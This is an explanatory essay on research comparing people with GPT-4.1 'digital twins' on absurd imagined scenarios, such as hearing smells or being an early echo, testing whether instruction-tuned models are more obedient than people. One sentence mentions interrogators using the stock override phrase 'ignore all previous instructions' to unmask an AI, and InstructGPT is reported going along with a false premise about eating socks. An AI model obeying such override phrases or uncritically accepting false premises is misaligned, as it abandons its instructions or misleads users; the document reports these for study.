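# Testing whether language models follow instructions as people do, using absurd imagined scenarios

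## What absurd scenarios are meant to test

An absurd scenario is an instruction to imagine something impossible or nonsensical, usually about oneself, such as "You can hear certain smells." The participant then answers an outcome question, in this case "How powerful do you feel?", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very powerful). In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave this item and two like it to 1,001 people, and to a language model imitating each person in turn.

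Asking participants how powerful they would feel if they could hear smells is meant to test how they treat the request, and the answer matters only as evidence of that. Developers train language models to do as a prompt asks. Survey participants have had no such training, so they may dismiss a silly instruction that a model would take seriously. If so, people's ratings should differ from models' ratings, and the difference would be evidence of how models treat instructions. Peng and colleagues did not find this difference, which is a good reason to examine the reasoning carefully.

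### Obedient models and imitated people

A language model first learns to continue text. If asked a question at that stage, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning then trains the model to do what a prompt asks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as teaching the model to answer in an instruction-and-response format. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early version from OpenAI. The company hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts and to rank the responses of the model GPT-3. It trained GPT-3 first on the written responses and then, by trial and error, to produce responses that would rank highly. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the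 time.

InstructGPT also went along with false premises when it should have objected. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Plain GPT-3 accepted the premise too, and wrote about tasting the essence of enlightenment. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT did this because few of its training prompts contained false premises. Going along with nonsense is therefore poor evidence of trained obedience without a comparison.

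These experiments compare language models with people, often with specific individuals. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a model built from one person's real responses and meant to answer new questions as that person would. The twins discussed here use data from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and other topics, taking an average of 2.42 hours each. Peng and colleagues pasted a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the model's prompt and then asked the new question.

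A persona prompt tells a model whom to answer as. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators held five-minute text conversations with the model and a real person side by side, then said which was human. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time with the persona prompt and 36% of the time with only minimal instructions.

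So a twin given an absurd scenario has two instructions, to answer as a particular person and to imagine something impossible. These can conflict. For example, if the person scoffs at silly questions, a twin that imitates them perfectly will also scoff instead of imagining the scenario.

### Why there are always two versions

A single average rating is hard to interpret. If people give the smell item a 3 and models give it a 4, the models may have taken it more seriously, or they may just tend to give higher ratings. Experimenters therefore write at least two versions of a scenario, called conditions, and randomly assign each participant to one. In the smell item, the other version is "You can smell certain sounds". Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in mood, temperament and how they use rating scales, so if their average ratings differ by more than chance would produce,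 the difference must come from the wording. This difference is called the condition effect.

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose people average 3.4 when they imagine hearing smells and 3.0 when they imagine smelling sounds. Their condition effect is 0.4. Suppose the models average 4.1 and 3.2, an effect of 0.9. The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(3.4 − 3.0) − (4.1 − 3.2) = −0.5

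Here the models are the more sensitive group, where sensitivity means the size of the effect regardless of its direction. Now suppose the models had moved by 0.4 in the opposite direction, rating the sound version higher. The interaction would rise to 0.8, but both groups would be equally sensitive. Because of such patterns, called crossovers, an interaction alone does not show that either group responds more strongly to what it reads.

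The obedience idea is a prediction about how sensitive participants' answers are to the version of the scenario they see. Only a participant who takes up the premise could have a reason to answer the two versions differently.

### What goes into an answer

In a passage published in 1931 and reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that people arguing about what would happen if p were true are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing from there. He had in mind people who are in doubt about p. For someone certain that p is false, he thought, the question has meaning only as a question about what follows from certain laws or from a hypothesis. Every reader of an absurd scenario is certain that it is false, and if the scenario is that smells are audible, there are no known laws to reason from.

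Ramsey's description covers two of the steps behind a rating, and the survey adds one more:

- **Accepting the premise.** The participant takes the scenario's stipulation, the thing it lays down as true, and reasons from inside it. For the moment, smells make noise.
- **Working out what would follow.** Would a smell-hearer notice a gas leak from two rooms away, or lie awake listening to the bin? The scenario leaves this open, along with how many smells "certain smells" covers.
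- **Reporting an answer.** The participant turns the conclusion into a number from 1 to 7, and people differ in how freely they use the ends of a scale.

In this test, obeying means accepting the premise, but the rating depends on everything in the list. A participant could tick 2 for several reasons. She may have imagined nothing and reported how powerful she feels at her desk. She may also have imagined the scenario fully and decided that a life of noisy smells would be miserable, or that it would be a modest gift, which she rated low because she rates everything low.

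Comparing conditions removes part of this difficulty. Differences in how people use the scale tend to cancel out, since chance spreads the cautious raters over both groups. Reasoning about what would follow from the premise does not cancel out, because the versions differ in what would follow. An effect of zero could mean that nobody accepted the premise, or that everybody did and concluded that hearing smells and smelling sounds would leave a person about equally powerful. An effect can also appear when nobody accepts the premise, if the word "hear" has grander associations than the word "smell". Sensitivity to the condition is therefore an indirect sign of obedience, and how good a sign it is depends on the scenario.

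### Why the premise should be absurd

An experimenter could study obedience with ordinary situations, and Peng and colleagues did that too. In one of their plausible scenarios the participant lies in bed, ready to fall asleep, with either a headache or a sharp pain in the foot, and then rates how serious it is and how likely they are to seek help. Most adults have had a headache and remember what they did about it. A model has no head, but it has processed an enormous amount of writing about headaches. If the two respond differently, the cause could be the memories, the writing or the attitude to the instruction, and the ratings will not say which. Nobody, on the other hand, has ever been an echo that arrives before its sound, which is the premise of another of the absurd items. That puts people and models on more equal terms. (The smell item is less pure in this respect, since synaesthesia,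 a condition in which one sense sets off another, comes fairly close to it.)

Absurd scenarios also guard against a model simply repeating results it saw in training. Earlier checks on digital twins relied heavily on well-known experiments, which, Peng and colleagues point out, may overlap with the underlying model's training data. A model that has absorbed a published result can reproduce the human effect without simulating anyone. No psychologist had published an effect of hearing smells on feelings of power, so the model had no such result to repeat. The researchers have since released their data, so this protection is weaker for later models, which may have trained on them.

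Even a new item can contain information a model can use. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), the computer scientist Peter Turney used a program far cruder than a language model to rate an invented name, Flugly. The program used a web search engine to count how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near other words. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rated Flugly 1 as a name for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a comic film and 10 for a teddy bear, which is roughly how people see it. Critics replied that the program ignored the end of the name, so it would have given the elegant "Fluviana" the same scores. Still, statistics about neighbouring words can produce a sensible-looking rating for something that does not exist.

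The last reason for using absurd premises, and the most interesting but least secure, is that people may take an absurd instruction less seriously than a model does. Peng and colleagues did not predict a direction for the absurd scenarios. They wrote only that they were curious whether people, finding the scenarios hard to imagine, would be less sensitive to the wording than the twins. Jones and Bergen's Turing test gives the hypothesis some support. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the other party would react, or tried a stock trick such as "ignore all previous instructions", though few did either. But those interrogators could read a whole reply, including its tone and hesitations. A rating on a seven-point scale shows neither, and a person who finds the question ridiculous still has to choose a rating.

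### Earlier tests with nonsense

Testing language models with nonsense was popular before anyone built a survey experiment on it. In 2020 the programmer Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3, then new and without instruction tuning, in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He began each session with five sensible questions and their correct answers, to establish the format. When he then asked nonsense questions, GPT-3 answered that his foot had two eyes and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker complained that the model could not reply "your question is nonsense". He advised judges in a Turing test to ask some nonsense questions and see whether the answers are those a human would give. He assumed that a person would object, and collected no human answers. A follow-up post, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, also treated the problem as a failure to notice nonsense.

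Two years later the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 similar questions, including one about the world record for walking across the English Channel. Hofstadter published the confident replies in *The Economist* and concluded that the model did not understand the concepts involved. The LessWrong forum user rictic responded with *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, which showed that GPT-3 often answered nonsensical questions with "yo be real" if the prompt told it to.

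It is debatable how far that vindicates the model. One commenter on the post observed that nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a reader needs strong evidence to conclude that a question is nonsense. Announcing that some of the questions will be nonsense makes the job much easier, and superficial cues such as an odd pairing of words might then be enough. Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating usual questions from unusual ones. He added "I don't know" as a permitted answer and asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. The question is meaningful, but GPT-3 treated it as nonsense and told him to be real. Across his short list of questions, GPT-3 did better than chance but not reliably.

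All of this concerned whether a model notices nonsense. An absurd scenario doesn't test that, because the word "imagine" already indicates that the premise is untrue. A model could recognise that smells are silent and still answer 6, and so could a person. Finding out whether the model responds as people do therefore requires asking people the same questions.

The psychologist Robert French had proposed doing so long before GPT-3. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) describes "rating games" in which an interrogator first polls a sample of people on fifty to a hundred odd questions, such as how good banana splits are as medicine or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. She then puts the same questions to a person and a machine, and judges the one whose answers are closer to the polled averages to be the human. French believed that a machine that had not lived a human life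 would always lose. In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) tried a version of the game on Turney's program, asking it and 26 students to rate lawyers as various things. The students gave the highest ratings to lawyers as slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program rated lawyers 1.06 out of 10 as slimeballs, slightly lower than it rated them as kangaroos.

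French and Labiouse also suggested that an interrogator discard every question the program answers as a person would and keep the rest. This is a good way to expose a machine, but it can't fairly measure how closely the machine resembles people, because keeping only those questions guarantees a difference between its answers and theirs. Experiments with absurd scenarios follow French in asking people as well as machines, but they compare how far each group's ratings move when the premise changes. Comparing the ratings themselves could mislead, because a model may rate every question a point higher than people do for reasons unrelated to the premise.

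## The experiment with echoes, smells and mirrors

Peng and colleagues made this kind of comparison between April and June 2025, in a survey called "Obedient Twins". They gave 1,001 people and each person's twin the same three tasks, to test the suspicion that obedience makes twins more sensitive than people to a survey's instructions. Participants argued against their own opinion on a political question, imagined three everyday situations and imagined three absurd ones.

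The survey was one of 19 in a larger study of how well digital twins can stand in for people in research. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, and Scimex carries the press release, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people they're based*. A November 2025 version had a milder title, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. Columbia Technology Ventures, the university's licensing office, lists both versions.

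### Building the twins

All the participants belonged to the Twin-2K-500 panel and had already answered its long questionnaire. More than half of the questions (279) came from personality tests. Another 85 tested cognitive ability, 48 came from experiments on common biases in judgement, and 34 concerned economic preferences. A further 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price, such as a large bottle of Purex detergent at $5.98, and the remaining 14 covered demographics such as age, income and religion. The panel answered in four waves, the last of which repeated some earlier questions to check how consistently people answered. When someone had answered a question twice, the researchers gave the twin the later answer.

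In an earlier test, twins built from this dataset predicted people's answers to questions left out of the prompt with an average accuracy of 72%. This was 88% of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers when asked again. However, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people, and a test with absurd scenarios depends on such effects.

For the new study, Peng and colleagues built every twin on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model dated 14 April 2025. They wrote one prompt per twin for each survey, containing the person's past answers and the new survey with its answers masked. They instructed the model to answer as that person, to stay consistent with the earlier answers and to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". The model returned its choices in a fixed, machine-readable format. If an answer was missing or fell outside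 the scale, the software sent the request again, so a twin could not skip an absurd question.

The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 0.7. At 0, a model almost always picks the most likely next word, while at higher settings it sometimes picks others. At 0.7, the same twin might answer 4 on one run and 5 on the next.

Each person saw a randomly chosen version of each scenario, and that person's twin received the same version. The two groups therefore had, at least nominally, the same mix of personalities in every condition.

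### The three absurd pairs

In one pair of scenarios, the participant is an echo. The first version begins, "You are an echo that occurs before the sound it repeats." The echo arrives slightly early and announces something nobody has said yet, which confuses the people who hear it. In the other version, the echo occurs during its sound and overlaps it almost perfectly, and listeners sense that something is a little wrong without knowing why. Participants then rated how content they were with their existence, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very content).

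The smell item (hearing smells or smelling sounds) is much shorter. In the last pair, the participant imagines being a mirror. One mirror exists in "a reality where photons have never been invented", so nobody has ever seen a reflection in it, though it is able to produce one. The other shows people as they were 11 minutes ago, "always 11 minutes", and reflects "only temporal shadows" instead of appearances. The outcome question is "How authentic do you feel?", again on a scale from 1 to 7.

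Peng and colleagues meant all of these differences to be arbitrary, so they predicted no direction, but some pairs are less arbitrary than others. The two smell versions differ by only a few words, and it is hard to see why either ability should feel more powerful. The mirrors differ in almost everything, and participants have a basis for judging their authenticity differently, because a mirror that shows everyone an old image is arguably deceptive, while one in a world without light has never shown anyone anything.

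### How far the ratings moved

The researchers analysed each pair with a regression that accounted for the link between each person and their twin. The table gives the condition effects in points on the seven-point scale. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the wording made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below .05.

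| Scenario pair | Outcome question | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Crossover? | People's effect minus twins' effect, after re-coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo before or during its sound | How content? | 0.13 (SE 0.11, p = .220) | 0.15 (SE 0.11, p = .152) | Yes | −0.02 (SE 0.16, p = .892) |
| Hearing smells or smelling sounds | How powerful? | 0.26 (SE 0.09, p = .006) | 0.19 (SE 0.09, p = .042) | Yes | 0.07 (SE 0.14, p = .625) |
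| Mirror without photons or 11 minutes late | How authentic? | 0.88 (SE 0.10, p < .001) | 0.56 (SE 0.10, p < .001) | No | 0.33 (SE 0.14, p = .019) |

Peng and colleagues at first found a significant interaction for all three pairs, which suggested that people and twins had responded differently every time. For the echoes and the smells, however, the interactions were unexpected crossovers, meaning that people gave higher ratings to one version and twins to the other. The obedience idea concerns how far answers move, and nobody had a theory about whether an early echo should be more content than a simultaneous one. The researchers therefore did the re-coding noted in the last column, so that the effects in both groups pointed the same way, and ran the test again.

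In the smell item, for example, people's ratings differed by 0.26 in one direction and twins' ratings by 0.19 in the other. The two effects are therefore 0.45 apart, but only 0.07 apart if direction is ignored, which could easily be chance. The crossovers still show a real disagreement between people and twins, but it is over which version to rate higher, not over sensitivity. The researchers' written results give the size of each effect but not which version each group rated higher, because they considered the direction meaningless.

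The results for the echo pair support few conclusions. Neither group's effect is clearly different from zero, and even the crossover is doubtful. The two effects, 0.13 and 0.15 in opposite directions, differ by 0.28. That is less than twice the likely standard error of about 0.15, so the original interaction can only have been barely significant.

The smell item is more informative about people. Swapping two senses in a five-word fantasy moved their average rating by about a quarter of a point, with only a small probability that chance alone would do as much. If people had simply dismissed the premise and reported how powerful they felt that afternoon, the two versions should have drawn the same ratings. (They might also have reacted to the words without imagining anything, which the ratings cannot rule out.)

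People and twins differed in sensitivity only for the mirrors, and in the opposite direction from what the obedience idea suggests. Becoming one mirror instead of the other shifted people by 0.88 and twins by 0.56. The difference is significant by the usual standard (p = .019), but testing three pairs gave three chances of a fluke, and the result narrowly misses the stricter threshold of .017 set by a common correction for this.

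### Arguing against oneself

The other tasks tested the same suspicion with requests that people could take seriously. In the self-persuasion task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that America should have a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They then considered the alternate point of view, wrote down one argument for it that they found compelling, and rated their agreement again. An obedient participant's second rating should move toward the alternate view.

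People moved an average of 6.17 points toward the opposing view, compared with 2.80 for the twins. The difference remained highly significant after the researchers adjusted for each participant's starting position (p < .001). People's responses also varied much more. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals scatter around their group's average, was 14.80 points, compared with 2.43 for the twins.

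People and twins received slightly different instructions. The survey software checked whether each person supported or opposed a basic income and told them which side to argue. The researchers could not adapt the twins' survey in this way, so they asked each twin for an argument that "takes a different position from yours", which left the twin to work out which side that was. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the difference between the groups, so the task is weaker evidence than its tiny p-value suggests.

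In an unplanned analysis, they also looked at participants with extreme views. People with extreme opinions moved slightly less than people near the middle, which would make sense if strong opinions come with more certainty. Among twins, the more extreme ones moved more. The researchers took this as initial evidence that twins may not reproduce people's sense of how sure they are. The twins' result could also occur if their second answers simply drifted back towards the average.

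The arguments themselves reflected little of the individual. On a measure of similarity in language, a person's argument scored 0.19 against their own twin's and 0.18 against a randomly chosen twin's. With a thousand pairs, this difference is statistically reliable but very small.

### Imagining everyday trouble

In the remaining task, the researchers varied three plausible situations. Besides the headache and the foot pain, participants imagined working on a team project, which in one version had a tight deadline and a teammate who was late with their part. They also imagined solving a puzzle, which in one version was difficult and had to be solved under time pressure while others watched. After each situation, they answered two questions on a seven-point scale, such as how anxious they felt and how confident they were of solving the puzzle, and the researchers averaged the two answers.

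| Situation | Effect in people | Effect in twins |
|---|---|---|
| Team project, with or without a late teammate | 0.44 (p < .001) | 0.10 (p = .193) |
| Puzzle, with or without pressure | 1.21 (p < .001) | 0.62 (p < .001) |
| In bed with foot pain or a headache | 0.12 (p = .100) | 0.57 (p < .001) |
| All three together | 0.59 (p < .001) | 0.43 (p < .001) |

A rise in these averages presumably means more trouble. A late teammate should lower trust, and an audience should raise anxiety and lower confidence. The averages therefore make sense only if the researchers first reversed the trust and confidence scores, which they do not mention doing.

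Overall, people were again more sensitive than twins (p = .006 for the interaction), but the result depended heavily on the situation. The puzzle shifted people's ratings about twice as far as the twins', and the late teammate hardly affected the twins. In the bed scenario, the twins were much more sensitive than people. Peng and colleagues describe them as more sensitive to imagined pain, but that description needs some care because both versions involved pain. The twins rated a sharp pain in the foot as a more serious complaint, or a better reason to seek help, than a headache, while people rated the two almost the same.

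The choice of mirror shifted people's answers by 0.88, twice as much as the everyday news that a colleague had let the team down. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and each everyday effect is an average of two ratings. But the shift shows that people's answers still responded to what they read, even when it was about photons and temporal shadows, and that they did not all answer at random or tick the same box.

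### The researchers' conclusion

Peng and colleagues reported no evidence that twins' obedience makes them more sensitive to survey instructions. If anything, they wrote, people responded more. The combined results of the three tasks fit that conclusion, but the bed scenario is the clear exception.

They state their conclusion about the absurd scenarios in two ways. In the detailed discussion, they say that people were more sensitive "if anything". In a summary table covering all 19 surveys, they drop that qualification and state that people were more sensitive to instructions to forecast their feelings in absurd scenarios. The cautious wording is better because only one of the three pairs showed a detectable difference in sensitivity. The standard errors for the other two comparisons, 0.16 and 0.14, leave room for a modest difference in either direction.

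### How closely the twins resembled their people

All of this concerns one kind of twin, and the rest of the study indicates how closely that kind matched the people it imitated. The 19 surveys produced 164 outcomes, on subjects from luxury goods to online privacy, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. Peng and colleagues first asked whether people who gave higher ratings than others had twins who also gave higher ratings. Across all outcomes the average correlation was 0.197, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. They compare this to the correlation between height and intelligence.

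The study also measured how close each twin's answer came to the person's own. An answer one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.833, and an exact match scores 1. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for GPT-4.1 with no information about the person. Twins built from only the 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, statistically indistinguishable from the full version. Adding hundreds of answers about someone's personality and habits therefore brought the model hardly any closer to what that person would say. The added answers did help the model tell one person from another, as the correlation for the demographic twins was only 0.145.

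The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, a pattern known as under-dispersion. In the survey on online privacy, every twin gave three of six advertising practices the lowest possible rating when asked how much each violated their privacy. People's average ratings for those practices ranged from 1.7 to 2.7. Nearly all the twins also said their father had finished high school but gone no further.

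The researchers repeated the study with GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, two of Google's Gemini models and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the panel's answers, and none significantly outperformed the original GPT-4.1. Setting GPT-4.1's temperature to 0 raised the average correlation to 0.232. They report these checks only for all the outcomes combined, so the published results on echoes, smells and mirrors come from GPT-4.1 alone.

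In the other surveys, twins were sometimes more sensitive than people and sometimes less. In one, some participants wrote about something they were grateful for, or about a time when they lacked control, and then rated their feelings. The exercise changed the twins' ratings more than people's. In another, a reminder to think about accuracy made twins more discerning about which headlines to share, while people showed no reliable change. But a digital certificate of authenticity raised people's opinion of a luxury product and did not change the twins'.

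Peng and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains part of this. Twins tended to show an effect when published research had already established it, perhaps because the model had learned the result in training. In surveys about default options, where people tend to keep whatever choice is already made for them, twins showed a strong effect in a classic scenario about organ donation and none in a newer one about green energy. People did the reverse. The absurd scenarios had no published result for the model to learn, which would help explain the twins' modest response to them. The self-persuasion task fits this explanation less well, since it came from published research and the twins still moved less than people did.

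Experts find it hard to predict how such comparisons will turn out. The researchers asked 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, to predict the condition effects in five of the other experiments. The true effect for people fell within the margin of error of the group's average prediction in all five, but the effect for twins fell outside it in three.

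## Why people may resist an absurd instruction, and why they often answer anyway

Changing the mirror moved people's ratings by almost a full point, and swapping two senses moved them by a quarter of a point. These results don't fit well with the idea that people resist absurd instructions, though it was never obvious that they would. Most of the relevant research comes from philosophers of fiction, child psychologists and pollsters, few of whom had language models in mind. Some of it gives reasons to expect resistance, but more of it suggests that adults who have agreed to take a survey will answer almost any question.

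### Can't, won't, and something easier

People asked to imagine being an echo that comes before its sound might fail to do so in different ways. One participant tries but can't, because an echo has no body or point of view. Another could probably manage it but finds the request silly and doesn't try. A third imagines something easier, such as a person who keeps finishing other people's sentences, and rates how content that person would be, perhaps without noticing that she has changed the question.

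Participants who can't imagine the scenario and those who won't should give similar ratings, since someone who has imagined nothing has little reason to rate the two echoes differently. Substitution, in which a participant imagines something else instead, is harder to detect because it can produce a difference of any size between the ratings. If she imagines the early echo as a person who interrupts and the simultaneous echo as a person who talks over everyone, she may well rate them differently and appear to have followed the instruction when she has not.

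### The puzzle of imaginative resistance

Philosophers use the term "imaginative resistance" for people's difficulty or unwillingness in imagining what a text calls for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, the discussion goes back to a 1757 essay by David Hume. Hume thought that readers could adjust to old poems in which princesses fetch water and kings cook their own dinner. But he objected to poets who described vicious conduct without condemning it: "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments." Philosophers have since argued over whether readers are unable or unwilling to imagine such things, and Hume's sentence is compatible with both views.

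Richard Moran named the phenomenon "imaginative resistance" in 1994. He imagined a *Macbeth* with the same events as Shakespeare's, in which the audience is to accept that Duncan's murder was unfortunate only because it disturbed Macbeth's sleep. Brian Weatherson later wrote a short story in which a couple stop to argue in the fast lane of a motorway. A driver called Craig shoots them for holding up the traffic, and the narrator concludes that he was right to do so. Readers accept the argument, the traffic jam and the shooting on the author's word, but they don't accept the verdict, which they take as only the narrator's opinion. The same readers happily accept flying cars and talking mice, so the puzzle is why they won't accept this moral judgement on the author's word too.

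Philosophers who think that readers can't comply usually say that some facts depend on others. Kendall Walton says that whether a killing is wrong depends on what happened and why, and that people cannot imagine this dependence working differently, or perhaps even understand what that would mean. On this view, an author who has described Craig's reasons has already settled that he did wrong. Jonathan Weinberg and Aaron Meskin offer a psychological version. In their model, a reader can put any sentence into her imagination, but her ordinary moral judgement also works on what she imagines. That judgement contradicts the author's sentence, which then does not stay in her imagination.

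Tamar Gendler argues that people carry facts and attitudes from realistic fiction into their own lives, and that they refuse to imagine a repugnant outlook because they do not want to adopt it. To show that impossibility alone does not stop readers from imagining something, she wrote a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven. She argues that readers can follow it by attending to one part at a time.

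Other philosophers deny that there is a puzzle. Kathleen Stock has argued that readers merely lack a context in which the strange claim would make sense, and that their difficulty goes away once they have one. Cain Todd adds that reactions vary with readers' beliefs and values, as one would expect of any use of the imagination.

### From murder to smells

Very little of this applies directly to absurd scenarios. The classic cases concern moral verdicts and are usually contrasted with strange facts, which readers are supposed to accept easily. "You can hear certain smells" is a strange fact. Gendler's explanation gives no reason to expect people to refuse to imagine it, because it offends nobody's conscience and nobody worries about still believing it after the survey.

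The "can't" accounts also extend to some cases without moral content. Weatherson describes a story in which Don Quixote's favourite piece of furniture is a television that is in every respect a common knife. He thinks readers cannot imagine this, because being a television depends on doing what televisions do. The early echo may have a similar problem, since an echo repeats a sound and it's not clear what would make something an echo if it came first. Contentment also seems to depend on having wants, and the scenario does not mention any. Audible smells are easier to imagine by this standard, because a person who hears them still has ears.

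Moran also separates hypothetical imagination, which means working out what would follow if something were true, from dramatic imagination, which means trying on a perspective and its feelings. Someone can conclude that a smell-hearer would have an advantage over other people without feeling powerful. The outcome question, "How powerful do you feel?", is literally about the feeling, but a participant who fails at the dramatic part can still give a considered answer based on that conclusion.

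Gregory Currie argues that people can imagine believing almost anything, but that what they can imagine wanting depends on what they already want. If he is right, a participant who doesn't know what an echo would want will probably fill the gap with her own wishes, such as not wanting to confuse everyone in the room.

### Strangeness and practice

The claim that strange facts are easy to imagine was long an assumption. Black and Barnes (2017), in *Measuring the unimaginable*, also assume that everyone can easily imagine dragons, while many people feel unable to imagine a world where morality works differently. They built a questionnaire, the Imaginative Resistance Scale, to measure how prone a person is to this difficulty. People answered its questions consistently (a reliability of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). Their scores also helped predict how easily they could imagine provocative scenarios,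 even after the researchers accounted for gender, politics and three related traits. The scale shows that people differ reliably in how much they resist imagining deviant morality, but someone who scores high might still imagine dragons or smells easily.

Kim, Kneer and Stuart tested this assumption in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*. They suspected that philosophers' moral examples were weirder than the factual examples they were compared with. Each of 845 Americans read one of 24 short texts. Half the texts contained a value judgement that readers would find hard to share, and the other half contained a false factual claim. In one text, Picasso's greatest student leaves behind a single canvas, painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches, which is described as beautiful. In other versions, the description ranged from "somewhat beautiful" to one of the most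 beautiful works ever made. Participants rated how unusual the claim was, how different a world would be in which it was true, and how much it would surprise them, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a weirdness score. Participants also rated how difficult the claim was to imagine, whether imagining it was possible, and whether they would accept it as true within a story.

| Rating | Variation that weirdness explains | Extra variation that the type of claim explains |
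|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of imagining the claim | 27.0% | 1.9% |
| Possibility of imagining the claim | 24.2% | 2.6% |
| Truth of the claim within the story | 6.1% | 13.2% |

Weird claims were hard to imagine whether they concerned values or facts. With the type of claim held constant, each extra point of weirdness was associated with about three-quarters of a point more difficulty on the seven-point scale. The procedure may explain some of that link, since the same people rated weirdness first and difficulty soon after. Even so, the result removes the main reason for thinking that absurd scenarios should be effortless to imagine, since a mirror in a universe without photons is surely weirder than a yellow painting.

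Whether readers accepted a claim as true within the story, however, depended more on the type of claim than on its weirdness. Readers were more willing to grant an author a strange fact than a strange judgement. These results suggest that people will often accept an absurd premise, such as smells making noise, even when they find it hard to picture.

Familiarity with a genre also affects how much people resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two studies from 2014 by Shen-yi Liao and colleagues. In one, people who were less familiar with a genre had more difficulty imagining a morally deviant claim in it and accepting the claim as true. In the other, changing the genre around a claim changed how much people resisted it. An act that shocks readers in a realistic story may be unremarkable in a myth. The encyclopedia also cites Nolan, who argues that readers can overcome resistance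 by reading playfully. On this view, much resistance comes from unfamiliarity with a kind of fiction and should lessen with practice.

Survey items are a strange form of writing, with one or two sentences of plot and a row of numbers. But the people in the Columbia study had plenty of practice with them, and those who couldn't tolerate odd questions had probably stopped taking surveys long before anyone asked them to imagine being a mirror.

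### Imagining something more ordinary

Experimenters rarely ask participants what they imagined. Lane, Ronfard and colleagues (2016), in *Children's imagination and belief*, did so with 39 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. An interviewer told each child to close their eyes and imagine, for example, a person making blue applesauce. The interviewer then asked "Can you imagine that or not?" and, whatever the child answered, asked what they had seen. Each child heard four improbable requests like this one and four impossible ones, such as imagining a person walking through a brick wall or turning an onion into a banana.

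The four-year-olds usually said they could imagine both improbable and impossible events. Older children also said they could imagine the improbable ones, but increasingly said they could not imagine the impossible ones. The researchers suspect that the youngest children overestimated their abilities, as young children do in many other tasks, or counted any attempt as a success.

The descriptions were more realistic than the popular picture of childhood would suggest. The children described the requested outcome in 30% of cases and a more ordinary one in 15%. One child, asked to imagine someone running for ten hours, described a person running for ten minutes. Another had the person walk around the brick wall instead of through it. In a further 8% of cases, the imagined event failed, as when the person walked into the wall and banged their head. Most of the remaining descriptions had no clear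 outcome.

The children's reports of whether they could imagine an event did not reveal whether they had substituted a more ordinary outcome. Their descriptions contained such an outcome 15% of the time when they said they could imagine the event and 16% when they said they could not. Asking participants whether they managed to imagine a scenario may therefore identify some who failed, but not those who imagined something else.

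Substitution was also more common for improbable events (20%) than for impossible ones (11%). This makes sense if people substitute when a similar ordinary event is available. Running for ten hours is similar to running for ten minutes, but an onion turning into a banana has no obvious everyday version. People may therefore substitute more often for the smell item than for the mirror without photons, because they can easily replace "hearing smells" with having a very good nose.

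Adults are probably less prone to this than children. Lane and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which preschoolers and adults continued either a realistic story or a fantastical one, about a boy who could fly. The preschoolers preferred ordinary events in both, while the adults preferred events that fit the story's opening. But adults also rely on ordinary knowledge. Jiang and Filik (2025), in *Expecting the unexpected*, asked people to complete sentences about dreams, where anything may happen. People expected less plausible events than usual, but their knowledge of the real world still largely constrained their expectations. In a second experiment, the researchers timed people reading about someone who dreams of putting meat and vegetables in a refrigerator or in a wardrobe. Readers relied on real-world knowledge at first, but by the end of the sentence they found the refrigerator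 harder to process than the wardrobe, as if they had adjusted and now expected something odd.

Moral psychologists have found that adults sometimes reject what a scenario stipulates. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov and colleagues (2018) studied dilemmas in which sacrificing one person will certainly save several. Across seven studies, participants replaced the stated certainty with their own estimate of how likely the outcome was, and those estimates affected their moral judgements. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) re-examined a well-known story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with no harmful consequences. Psychologists had used the story to argue that people condemn the act without being able to give a reason. Royzman and colleagues found that participants tended not to believe that the act was harmless, so they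 did have a reason to condemn it.

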